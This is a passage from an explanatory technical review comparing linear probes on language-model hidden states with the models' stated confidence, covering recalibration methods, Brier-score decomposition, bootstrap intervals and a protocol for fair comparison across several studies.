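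*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) warns that this flexibility tends to make isotonic regression overfit small samples. If the ten highest-scoring claims in the calibration set are all true, isotonic regression gives them a probability of 1, along with any later claim that scores as high. But ten claims that each have a 90% chance of being true will all be true about 35% of the time. A single false claim given a probability of 1 makes the log score infinite. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compared the methods on 15 datasets, using decision-tree classifiers rather than probes. By its measure, overconfidence was risky on 11 datasets after isotonic regression, compared with 6 without recalibration and 3 after Platt scaling. Platt scaling is therefore the safer choice for a probe with a few hundred spare labels.

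Dies and colleagues used a version of Platt scaling with three outcomes. Their statements could be true, false or neither, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which combines two invented names. Their main probe has one maximum-margin scorer per outcome. Each one scores the hidden state at every token of the statement and keeps the highest score. This gives a statement three raw scores, r. The probability of outcome k is then

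exp(βₖ·r + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ·r + cⱼ)

so the probability of "true" depends on all three scores. For statements about cities, they trained the scorers on 3,999 examples, fitted the β and c values on another 1,398 and kept 1,855 for testing. They also gave a probe based on class means the same recalibration. Its probabilities for single statements and for statements of the form "Given x, P" contradicted each other more, so recalibration doesn't make all probes equally good.

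### A probe for language-model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to estimate whether such a judge had picked the better of two responses. They tested eight judges, including Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and versions of them with extra training as judges.

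Each probe was trained on 4,000 verdicts. Half came from tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, and half from human preferences between responses. The probe's input was the hidden state at the last token, taken from a layer near the middle for most models. The judge was prompted to mention any doubts in its reasoning, so the probe could also use these.

Radharapu and colleagues trained the probe's linear output with Brier loss, without a sigmoid, and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A hidden state in the 70-billion-parameter Llama has 8,192 numbers, about twice the number of training examples, but a penalty on large weights and a limit of ten passes through the data limited how closely the probe could fit those examples. Pushing outputs below 0 or above 1 also doesn't reduce the squared error, so minimizing it doesn't make the weights grow indefinitely.

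The baselines were the judge's stated confidence and two measures of agreement among ten sampled verdicts. The table shows the average ECE for the six judges that are not mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token). For agreement, it uses the measure based on the most common verdict.

| Test set | Probe | Stated confidence | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
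| Tasks with correct answers | 0.042 | 0.134 | 0.165 |
| Human preferences | 0.066 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| JudgeBench (new, difficult) | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.190 |
| RewardBench (new, easier) | 0.129 | 0.040 | 0.082 |

The probe did best on the first three sets, although sample agreement was slightly better for both Qwen judges on human preferences. For GPT-OSS-20B, one of the mixture-of-experts models, the result depended on the measure. One form of sample agreement had a lower ECE than the probe on the tasks with correct answers (0.098 against 0.119), but the probe did better on the Kuiper statistic, which tracks the running total of errors as confidence rises (0.069 against 0.093).

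On RewardBench, the probe was underconfident. Judges were right about 86% of the time there, compared with 67% on JudgeBench, and the probe's probabilities had been scaled mostly on harder material. Stated confidence was well calibrated on RewardBench largely by coincidence. The small Llama judge with extra training had an accuracy of 84% and an ECE of 0.007 there, so its average stated confidence was also about 84%. On JudgeBench, its accuracy fell to 55% and its ECE was 0.263, so its average stated confidence was probably still about 81%.

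Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable in fields such as medicine, where false positives are harmful. The probe's high-confidence verdicts were right more often than those with high stated confidence, but there were fewer of them. Someone using the probe who relies only on high-confidence verdicts would therefore have to check more verdicts by hand.

The probe's advantage in discrimination was much smaller. Its AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, exceeding that of stated confidence by less than 0.02 for five of seven judges and falling below it for GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the improvement was in calibration, and recalibrating stated confidence with the same 4,000 labels might have removed some of it. The study reports no Brier scores, so it doesn't show how much the probe improved the measure it was trained to minimise.

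Using the probe took about a tenth of the computation of sampling ten verdicts. It has no such advantage over stated confidence, which also needs only one verdict. The probe requires labelled verdicts and access to the judge's hidden states, and it may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

The study also compared Brier loss with log loss and *focal loss*, a variant of log loss that gives less weight to examples the probe already gets right. These are the ECEs for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with the best of the focal settings:

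| Loss | Correct answers | Human preferences | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.150 | 0.164 | 0.218 | 0.065 |
| Focal | 0.051 | 0.063 | 0.097 | 0.044 |
| Brier | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.120 |

Focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule. For example, with an exponent of 1 and equal class weights, the expected loss for a claim that is true 70% of the time is lowest when the probe gives it a probability of 0.62. The best setting here used an exponent of 20 and gave correct verdicts three times the weight of incorrect ones, so its good results are hard to explain by theory.

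A missing sigmoid may be a simpler explanation for the poor results with log loss. In the description of the training, the confidence scores are the probe's logits, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and no sigmoid is mentioned. If that also applied to the probes trained with log loss, a logit of 2 became a confidence of 1 instead of 0.88, and the probes would have looked overconfident for a reason unrelated to the loss.

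### Linear and multilayer probes

A *multilayer probe* passes several weighted sums through a nonlinear function before combining them, so it can detect patterns that a linear probe can't. Kale compared both kinds with 600 training and 400 test examples per subject. The comparison included ridge regression, which minimises squared error on a linear output, with a penalty on large weights. The table gives the average ECE for probes applied after the answer:

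| Probe | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| One hidden layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Kale concludes that the hidden states already encode correctness in a largely linear way, and that extra capacity mainly causes overfitting. The evidence for overfitting is strong. A probe that was always certain and wrong 48% of the time would have an ECE of 0.48, so the multilayer probes were probably both overconfident and little better than guessing in mathematics. The evidence for linearity is weaker, because a multilayer probe with more examples and a well-chosen penalty might have done better. The result still supports using a linear probe when labels are scarce.

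Logistic regression, which minimizes log loss, had less than half the ECE of ridge regression, which minimizes squared error, on factual questions. But squared error beat log loss on three of the four test sets for the Llama judge. The studies used different tasks, penalties and numbers of examples, so we can't tell from them which loss is better. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* tested linear probes on 15 combinations of image model and dataset, and no loss was best in all 15. For one family of models, changing the loss reliably gained little beyond what temperature scaling achieved.

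## How can the comparison be made fair?

The main objection to comparing a probe with a model's own probabilities is that only the probe has learned from labelled examples of when the model is right. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the probe for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, learned from 9,987 answers marked right or wrong. The model got only an instruction to state its confidence from 1 to 100. If the probe then has a lower Brier score, the hidden state may hold better information about the answer, but the probe may also have just learned from the labels how often this model is right.

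Reasoning models also get feedback, since they are trained partly with rewards for correct answers, but these rewards don't depend on confidence. As Xi and colleagues point out, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a confident correct answer, so the training doesn't directly reward accurate statements of confidence.

A fair comparison sets the probe against the best use of the same labels on the model's output. Someone who has labels can use them to train a probe and may not care where its advantage comes from, but they could instead use the labels to recalibrate the model's stated confidence, which requires no access to hidden states.

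Some studies have good reasons not to treat recalibration as a competitor. *REHEARSE* (2025), which improves stated confidence without training, omits temperature scaling and isotonic regression because they need labelled data. *BaseCal* (2026) includes temperature scaling, but only as a supervised reference beside its label-free competitors. Both choices make sense for methods that use no labels. Probes are trained on labels, so a study of probes can't exclude recalibration for this reason.

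### Four comparisons

The simplest comparison is *raw against raw*, which uses both numbers without adjustment. It shows which source is more accurate as it stands, but not why. In a comparison of this kind, the probe of Sarfati and colleagues did better than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093.

The second comparison recalibrates both sources on the same labels. This removes most errors of scale, so any remaining gap mainly reflects discrimination. Yang and colleagues did this for their baselines, applying isotonic regression to stated confidence and P(True) with the same training and test questions they used for their linear probe.

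Recalibration can also change which output probability is the strongest baseline. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports these Brier scores for four signals from a model's output:

| Signal | Raw | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Direct mean | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Computed confidence | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Entropy | 0.663 | 0.189 |

Frequency had the best raw score of the four signals, but the two worst signals became the two best after Platt scaling. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so its raw value is not a probability of being correct. The linear probe had the lowest Brier score both before and after recalibration, but its final score of 0.184 was only 0.003 lower than computed confidence's.

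The third comparison is between the probe and *a model fine-tuned on the same labels*. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) tested a probe on a frozen model, the same probe with small trainable additions to the model's weights (LoRA), and LoRA combined with a prompt about whether the answer is correct. Changing the model's internal features and using the prompt were both key to good performance. About 1,000 labelled examples were enough to beat simpler baselines, and the benefit of adding more shrank after about 5,000. If a fine-tuned model matches the probe, then training can teach the model to express in its output the information the probe extracts. But fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, so the result is weaker evidence about the original model.

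The last comparison is between the probe and a classifier given only surface features, such as the length of the answer and the probability of its tokens. If this classifier does as well as the probe, there is no need to look at hidden states. If it does worse, the probe must be using something else, though that could still be a simple property of the question, such as its topic. A second classifier given only the text of the question would help to check this.

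### How to spend the labels

Labelled examples can improve a model's output either as solved examples in the prompt or as data for recalibrating its probabilities. Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared these two uses in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*. Their method multiplies the model's output probabilities by a small matrix, adds a constant to each, and converts the results back to probabilities. It doesn't use hidden states, despite its name. GPT-2-XL, an early language model, classified the sentiment of short texts with 66.3% accuracy when its prompt contained four solved examples. Adding ten more examples to the prompt raised this to 68.9%, while using those ten to fit the recalibration raised it to 86.2%. Recalibration was also more accurate on the other two tasks. A careful comparison would try both uses, because these accuracies from a weak model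 don't show which would give a current model the better Brier score.

A study can recalibrate every method on the same labels and still give one of them more labels in total. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an answer is wrong from hidden states and token statistics. Its evaluation is a useful example, although its estimator isn't a linear probe. Every method judged the same fixed answers and was recalibrated with a two-parameter sigmoid fitted on 103 to 123 examples. With Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining several facts, the estimator's Brier score was 0.117. The best output-based measure was semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, and it scored 0.158.

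However, the estimator had also learned from another 512 labelled questions. The sigmoid has only two parameters, so fitting it on 512 more examples would probably have improved the recalibrated output measures very little. But a classifier could have used those examples to combine several output measures into a better one.

A simple way to equalise the labels is to give both methods the same pool and split it however suits each one. With 1,000 labels, a researcher might fit the probe's weights on 800 and recalibrate it on the other 200, but use all 1,000 to recalibrate the model's stated confidence. Repeating this with 50, 200 and 5,000 labels would show how many are needed for a probe to be worth training. Platt scaling fits two parameters and a probe has thousands, so recalibrated stated confidence may well score better when labels are scarce.

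### Half of the gap on TriviaQA

Xi and colleagues made versions of all four comparisons. They tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified. All the questions have short factual answers. Each model answered every question ten times, each time reasoning before it wrote an answer and a confidence. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, marked the answers against reference answers.

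The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token before the answer, when the reasoning is complete. It learned only from TriviaQA training questions. The researchers fitted the recalibration of stated confidence on the same 10,000 questions, so both sources had the same labels. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on the TriviaQA test questions:

| Source | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
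|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.636 |
| Stated confidence | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.825 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.131 | 0.047 | 0.825 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.128 | 0.013 | 0.825 |
| Surface features | 0.128 | 0.042 | 0.858 |
| Probe | 0.081 | 0.015 | 0.948 |

The model was right 72.9% of the time, so always forecasting 72.9% would give a Brier score of 0.729 × 0.271 = 0.198. The raw stated confidence scores only slightly better.

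The raw Brier score gap between stated confidence and the probe is 0.103. Isotonic regression removes 0.056 of it, a little over half, and leaves 0.047. Both sources then have an ECE of about 0.01, so the remaining gap must come mostly from discrimination. The AUROCs, 0.825 for stated confidence and 0.948 for the probe, support this. On this dataset, then, the probe is far better calibrated before recalibration. After a simple recalibration on the same labels, the two sources are about equally well calibrated, but the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones better.

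The surface-feature classifier used the length of the reasoning, the stated confidence, the number of hesitations and the token probability. It had the same Brier score as recalibrated stated confidence, so the other three features added little. A model fine-tuned on the probe's training questions came closer, with a score of 0.100, but it wrote its own answers, so the test was slightly different.

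The result for Ministral was similar. Its stated confidence scored 0.263, isotonic regression lowered this to 0.188, and the probe scored 0.105.

### Checking the decomposition

The paper also splits the Brier scores into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, using ten bins of equal width. These are the terms for Qwen on the easiest and hardest datasets:

| Source | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Sum of terms | Actual Brier score |
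|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, stated | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.187 | 0.184 |
| TriviaQA, probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.081 |
| SimpleQA, stated | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.546 | 0.532 |
| SimpleQA, probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

On TriviaQA, the sources differ by 0.051 in reliability and 0.057 in resolution, so each accounts for about half of the gap by this method too.

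Isotonic regression improved the Brier score of the stated confidence by 0.056, although the reliability term is only 0.052 and recalibration shouldn't be able to remove more miscalibration than there is. The discrepancy arises because the reliability term is computed from bins, which can hide miscalibration within them. When Xi and colleagues grouped the TriviaQA questions by average stated confidence, accuracy was 54.6% in the group averaging 0.907 and 89.1% in the group averaging 0.938. A bin from 0.9 to 1 merges these groups, but isotonic regression can assign them different probabilities.

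The same problem explains why the terms for stated confidence don't add up to the actual scores. Xi and colleagues report a discrepancy of 0.003 to 0.006, but the discrepancy calculated from their figures for Qwen is 0.014 on SimpleQA and 0.017 on NQ-open. These differences are too small to affect their conclusions, since the raw gaps on those datasets are 0.456 and 0.239.

Two sources that score the same answers should have identical uncertainty terms. The terms differ here because Qwen gave a usable confidence for 98.0% of its TriviaQA answers and 84.9% of its SimpleQA answers, while the probe scored all of them. On SimpleQA, the uncertainty term of 0.067 implies that Qwen was right about 7.2% of the time when it gave a usable confidence, compared with 6.6% overall.

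### Datasets the probe had not seen

Neither the probe nor the recalibration used labels from the other three datasets. The table gives Brier scores for Qwen and for two constant forecasts. One forecast is the true base rate of each dataset, and the other is the 72.9% accuracy from TriviaQA.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Constant, true base rate | Constant, 72.9% | Stated | Stated, isotonic | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
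| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.196 | 0.409 | 0.455 | 0.229 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.246 | 0.330 | 0.416 | 0.276 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.062 | 0.501 | 0.532 | 0.203 | 0.076 |

On all three datasets, the raw stated confidence does worse than always predicting 72.9%. Isotonic regression helps a great deal but no longer makes stated confidence well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.274. Isotonic regression always converts the same stated number to the same probability, so if the model gives 95 as often on hard questions as on easy ones, a conversion learned on easy questions leaves it overconfident on the hard ones.

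The probe adapted much better. In its training data, 73.5% of the answers were right, yet its reliability term on EntityQuestions rounded to 0.000. Its probabilities must have fallen as the questions got harder, presumably because the hidden states differed. The surface-feature classifier didn't adapt this way. It averaged 0.285 on the three datasets, worse than recalibrated stated confidence at 0.236. So the probe's advantage on new datasets doesn't come from the four surface features.

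A fair comparison also needs a base-rate forecast, as the results on SimpleQA show. The probe's Brier score of 0.076 is far better than the 0.532 from the model's own probabilities, but a constant forecast of 6.6% would have scored 0.062. In the decomposition, miscalibration adds 0.019 to the probe's score, while resolution subtracts only 0.004. The probe also fell short in a second evaluation with the same training recipe, scoring 0.089. However, choosing 6.6% requires labels from SimpleQA, and the probe easily beats the constant that TriviaQA would have suggested. The probe was useful for recognising that the dataset was hard, but much less useful for identifying which questions the model could answer.

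Xi and colleagues also trained a new probe on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where Qwen was right about 84% of the time. The probe's Brier score was 0.103 and the stated confidence's was 0.130, compared with about 0.137 for the base-rate forecast. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, the probe scored 0.137 and the stated confidence 0.160.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the ranking reversed. The TriviaQA probe had a Brier score of 0.236, far worse than the 0.052 of stated confidence, although the probe's AUROC was much higher (0.864 against 0.638). Qwen got 94.4% of the scored answers right, and the probe, whose scale came from harder questions, was badly underconfident. Assigning 94.4% to every answer would have scored 0.053, so stated confidence had the better score mainly because the model's usual high numbers happened to suit an easy test.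 Recalibrating both sources on some mathematics problems would probably give the probe the better Brier score, but Xi and colleagues did no recalibration on this set.

### Questions or answers

The probe was weak at ranking answers to the same question, though how weak varied by dataset. Qwen's probe scored the right answer above the wrong one 74% of the time on TriviaQA, only 56% on SimpleQA, and 65% overall. Ranking answers by how often the model gave them worked about as well for Qwen (64% overall) and slightly better than the probe for Ministral (67% against 64%).

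The probe therefore helped little in choosing among answers. When Qwen answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, the answer with the highest probe score was right for 77.8% of questions, and the most common answer was right for 77.1%. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of questions.

This affects the fairness of the comparison in two ways. First, sample agreement should be one of the baselines, because it also varies from question to question. Second, the size of the probe's advantage depends on the mix of questions. Only 266 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions had both right and wrong answers among the ten samples. On the others, the answers were all right or all wrong, so knowing whether the model can answer the question is enough to judge every answer. The probe's advantage would probably be smaller on the 266 mixed questions alone.

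### A protocol

The following rules would make a comparison between a probe and a model's output much harder to dispute.

1. *Both sources score the same answers.* The researcher generates and stores the answers first, as Shi and colleagues did. If each source came with its own answers, a lower Brier score could mean only that one set of answers was easier to judge.

2. *The data splits are by question.* All ten answers to a question go into the same split, and so do duplicates of the question, so that the probe can't do well by memorising. For MMLU-Pro, Xi and colleagues removed questions whose text matched a training question.

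3. *Validation questions decide the layer, the penalty and the prompt.* Xi and colleagues searched 1,760 probe configurations for Qwen but describe a single prompt for its stated confidence, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. The choice of probe mattered less than the choice of source. Among the 40 configurations that were almost tied on TriviaQA validation questions, the worst ECE on NQ-open was 0.164, still far below the 0.436 of stated confidence.

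4. *Data from a supposedly new dataset play no part in these choices.* An earlier version of the selection by Xi and colleagues also used validation questions from EntityQuestions and NQ-open. Dropping them left Qwen's probe unchanged and moved Ministral's by one layer.

5. *Neither source has access to the correct answer.* The reference answer and the grade must not appear in the prompt or anywhere before the token where the probe reads the hidden state. The model's own remarks about its confidence are allowed there, but the report should mention them. About 23% of Qwen's responses contained a confidence figure in the reasoning, so the probe could use it too.

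6. *The report shows how missing scores affect the result.* Qwen gave a usable number for only 72.3% of its NQ-open answers. Its stated confidence scored 0.416 on those answers, 0.404 on questions where all the compared methods had enough scores, and 0.397 when each missing score counted as 0. The last rule can flatter a source. On SimpleQA it lowered the score from 0.532 to 0.439, because a missing confidence usually accompanied a wrong answer, for which 0 is a perfect forecast. Some gaps are also avoidable. On MATH-500, 30% of the scores were missing, mostly because Qwen wrote numbers in braces and the program failed to read them.

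7. *People check a sample of the labels.* A wrong label turns the squared error of a forecast of 0.9 from 0.01 into 0.81, or the reverse. No single error can change by more than 1, so if 0.5% of labels are wrong, the Brier score moves by at most 0.005. In an audit of 200 answers, Xi and colleagues found one grading error. In a second audit, correcting two of 500 labels changed the probe's Brier score from 0.0718 to 0.0715.

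Even rare grading errors can bias the comparison if they follow a pattern. The probe learns from the grader's labels, and the same grader marks the test. If the grader consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the probe can learn to give that kind a high probability, which improves its Brier score. Stated confidence isn't fitted to the grader's labels unless the researcher recalibrates it, and even then it can't single out those answers. The grader and the model in this study both belong to the Qwen family, so they may make the same mistakes. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out such errors. Testing both the probe and stated confidence on labels from people would be a stronger check.

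### The paired bootstrap

The last step is to check whether the difference in Brier scores could be due to the choice of test questions. A *bootstrap* estimates this by drawing new test sets from the existing one. It is *paired* if both sources are scored on the same drawn questions.

Suppose a test has only five questions, with these average squared errors:

| Question | Stated confidence | Probe | Difference |
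|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each question, average each source's squared error over all the answers to that question, and subtract the probe's average from the other source's. This gives the last column.
2. Average the differences. Here the result is 0.12, which is the gap between the Brier scores of 0.302 and 0.182.
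3. Draw five questions at random, allowing repeats, and average their differences. Drawing questions 2, 2, 3, 5 and 1 gives 0.18, while 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5 gives 0.03.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times. Xi and colleagues use 5,000 draws for their intervals.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

In this example the interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.294. It includes zero, so five questions are not enough to show that the probe is better, although its Brier score is much lower. Nearly all of the probe's advantage comes from questions 2 and 4, and some draws contain neither.

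Each draw must be a question with all its answers, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Xi and colleagues have 10,000 answers per dataset but only 1,000 questions. If the ten answers to each question were always equally good, treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

Pairing matters because the probe and the model's own probabilities tend to do badly on the same questions. Separate intervals include this shared variation, but it cancels in the difference. In the study by Xi and colleagues, two of the fine-tuned models had ECEs of 0.137 ± 0.018 and 0.110 ± 0.020 on NQ-open. These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the difference ran from 0.021 to 0.033, well above zero.

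The paper gives separate intervals for the probe and stated confidence. On TriviaQA, they are 0.080 ± 0.009 for the probe and 0.128 ± 0.010 for recalibrated stated confidence. These are so far apart that a paired interval would hardly change the conclusion.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports an advantage of 0.003. If the per-question differences in Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval has a half-width of 1.96 × 0.15/√n, and narrowing it to 0.003 takes about 9,600 questions. Shi and colleagues' estimator beat semantic entropy by 0.0004 on one set of 1,024 questions, which is too little to count as evidence either way.

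This bootstrap treats the probe and the recalibration map as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the results depend on which training examples were chosen. That may matter little with thousands of labels, but with a few hundred, the researcher should also resample the training questions each time, refit both the probe and the recalibration map, and score them on the resampled test questions.

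## What have direct comparisons found?

Researchers have compared probes with output probabilities in forecasting, mathematics, factual questions and the oversight of AI systems. Without recalibration, the probe usually has the lower calibration error. When researchers also use the labels to recalibrate the model's own probabilities, which method does better depends on the model and the task. For one reasoning model, the probe does worse than the recalibrated probabilities on all seven datasets.

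### A forecaster with equal discrimination

Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. The questions have short answers, such as the name of the court that will hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge. Most prompts include up to five news articles. The model reasons, gives an answer and states the probability that the answer is correct. Another language model marks the answer once the outcome is known.

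The test set has 302 questions with ten attempts at each, or 3,020 forecasts. The probe and the stated probability have nearly the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe has a lower ECE (0.044 compared with 0.093). Neither was recalibrated.

The probe therefore separates right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the stated probability does. Its advantage is that its probabilities are closer to the observed frequencies. Stated probabilities below 0.5 are also close to those frequencies, but forecasts stated at about 0.75 are right only 44% of the time, and those at 0.93 only 70%. Someone with labelled forecasts could correct these errors without a probe, and training the probe also required labels, for one attempt at each of about 52,000 questions. Isotonic regression would suit this pattern better than Platt scaling, because a Platt curve that fits the two overconfident groups would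 also lower 0.3 to 0.16, although forecasts in that range need almost no correction.

The model's stated probabilities have a Brier score of 0.190. The model is right about 37% of the time, so always forecasting 37% would score about 0.233. The paper shows the probe's Brier scores only as colours in a chart, but a rough estimate is possible. About 22% of the stated probabilities are above 0.9. If these average 0.93 and are right 70% of the time, their overconfidence adds 0.22 × 0.23², or about 0.012, to the Brier score. Correcting this group alone would lower the score to about 0.178. The probe has half the calibration error of the stated probabilities and the same discrimination, so its Brier score is probably close to 0.178.

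This probe is linear only in a loose sense. At each token position, it computes two groups of 64 weighted sums of the hidden state, each group with its own weights. It multiplies every sum in the first group by every sum in the second and averages each product over the positions. The 4,096 averages then go into the usual weighted sum and sigmoid. The products can capture patterns that a probe on the average hidden state would miss. For example, if a sum from one group is 2 at one token and −2 at the next, and a sum from the other is 3 and then −3, each sum averages to zero but their product averages to 6.

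The extra flexibility requires about 528,000 trained weights, compared with 4,096 for an ordinary linear probe on this model. Sarfati and colleagues compared three types of probe at 36 layers and seven positions. They scored all 756 combinations on the same 3,020 forecasts used for the final result, so the probe's figures may be slightly too favorable. The type of probe also affected calibration. Probes that learned to weight some tokens more than others discriminated well but stayed overconfident.

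Much of the information in both the probe's output and the model's stated confidence seems to come from the question and the articles. A probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The stated confidence of a larger version of the forecaster hardly changed when it answered without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions between the two conditions. The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't.

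### Two models without forecasting training

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two general-purpose open-weight models. They trained each probe on 11,835 attempts, chose its layer and type on separate validation questions, and tested it on 2,960 attempts. They again recalibrated neither source.

| Model | Source | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Probe | 0.768 | 0.054 |
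| GLM-4.7-Flash | Stated probability | 0.669 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Probe | 0.783 | 0.102 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Stated probability | 0.691 | 0.255 |

The probe for GLM-4.7-Flash averages the hidden states over all tokens and takes a weighted sum, so it is fully linear. The probe for GLM-4.5-Air uses a learned weighting of the tokens. Both probes rank forecasts better than the stated probabilities, by 0.09 to 0.10 in AUROC. Recalibration could remove most of the calibration gap on these models but would leave most of the discrimination gap. The GLM comparisons include no Brier scores.

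The probes read the prompt and the reasoning up to the final answer, but the reasoning can already contain a draft of the answer or its probability. To check whether the probes relied on these drafts, the researchers repeated the comparison without such cases. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 attempts had both a usable stated probability and reasoning without a drafted answer. The probe's lead in AUROC on these was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111), so this could be due to chance. For GLM-4.5-Air, the lead was 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) on the 1,747 attempts that remained after the researchers removed those with a probability in the reasoning. Probes trained on shuffled labels did little better than guessing.

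A drafted answer doesn't seem to give the probe an unfair advantage, because it doesn't reveal whether the answer is right, and the model also has its answer available when it states a probability. A drafted probability is more of a concern, since the probe might just be rescaling the model's own number. The result for GLM-4.5-Air is evidence against that explanation. However, the checks cover only AUROC, so they don't show how much the calibration gap would change.

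### When Platt scaling removes the lead

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested whether confidence scores can help decide when to trust an AI system's judgement and when to trust a person's. Its probes read Qwen3.5-9B's hidden state at the last token of a completed answer, in the middle layer. Platt scaling narrowed the linear probe's lead in Brier score over the best output signal to 0.003, as the previous section described. The ECEs tell a different story:

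| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 |
| Multilayer probe | 0.125 | 0.039 |
| Frequency (agreement among five answers) | 0.130 | 0.037 |
| Direct mean (stated confidence) | 0.221 | 0.020 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 |

Before scaling, the linear probe was much better calibrated than stated confidence but slightly worse than agreement among sampled answers. After scaling, it was the worst calibrated of the six methods by ECE, although it still had the lowest Brier score, 0.184. The multilayer probe was better calibrated but had a higher Brier score, 0.196.

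The linear probe has the best Brier score despite having the worst ECE, so it must have better resolution. ECE is the average gap between forecasts and frequencies, while the reliability term is the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average gap. The probe's ECE of 0.072 therefore implies a reliability term of at least 0.005. If the best output signal's reliability term is close to zero, the probe's resolution is about 0.008 higher, and a better recalibration could extend its lead. But the study gives no sample size alongside these scores, so the lead could be due to chance.

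The low ECEs after scaling may also hide larger errors within each dataset, because they pool several datasets. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered about 8% of the questions in one factual search dataset and 77% in a dataset about unsafe actions by AI agents. In an equal mix of the two, a source that assigned every answer a probability of about 42% would have a pooled ECE near zero, yet it would be off by about 35 percentage points on each dataset. The commercial models in the study had errors of this kind. Recalibration brought the pooled ECE of their output signals down to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Someone who uses a model for only one kind of task would see the larger error.

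The study also tested a predictor made by training small additions to Qwen3.5-9B's weights, with a new output that predicts whether an answer is correct. On 536 questions, this predictor had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.212 for agreement among five answers. Only the predictor had temperature scaling, so part of the gap may come from recalibration. Within datasets, the predictor's average AUROC was 0.728 and the agreement measure's was 0.698, a difference that could be due to chance.

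The trained predictor's advantage was clearest where the model kept repeating the same mistake. On a test of judging whether an AI agent's behaviour is suspicious, the model gave the same answer all five times for 62% of the questions. Agreement gives all of those questions the same score, and its AUROC was only 0.560, compared with 0.665 for the trained predictor.

### Predicting success before the answer

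Yang and colleagues compared a linear probe with recalibrated output probabilities on seven datasets and three open-weight models. The probe's input is the hidden state at the last token of the question, averaged over all layers. The target is the model's success rate on a question, measured over 100 sampled answers, so their Brier scores are not comparable with those for single answers.

The researchers obtained two probabilities from the model's output. For the first, the stated confidence, they told the model to reason about its uncertainty and then say how likely it was to answer the question correctly. For the second, they asked whether it was able to answer correctly and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They call this second probability P(True), but it is closer to P(IK) because it concerns the question alone. They then recalibrated both probabilities by isotonic regression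 on the questions they had used to train the probe.

The table gives the probe's Brier score followed by the best score from the model's output, with or without recalibration:

| Dataset (test questions) | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (1,000) | **0.110**, 0.167 | **0.116**, 0.148 | 0.103, **0.081** |
| SimpleQA (1,000) | **0.013**, 0.014 | 0.031, **0.027** | 0.026, **0.022** |
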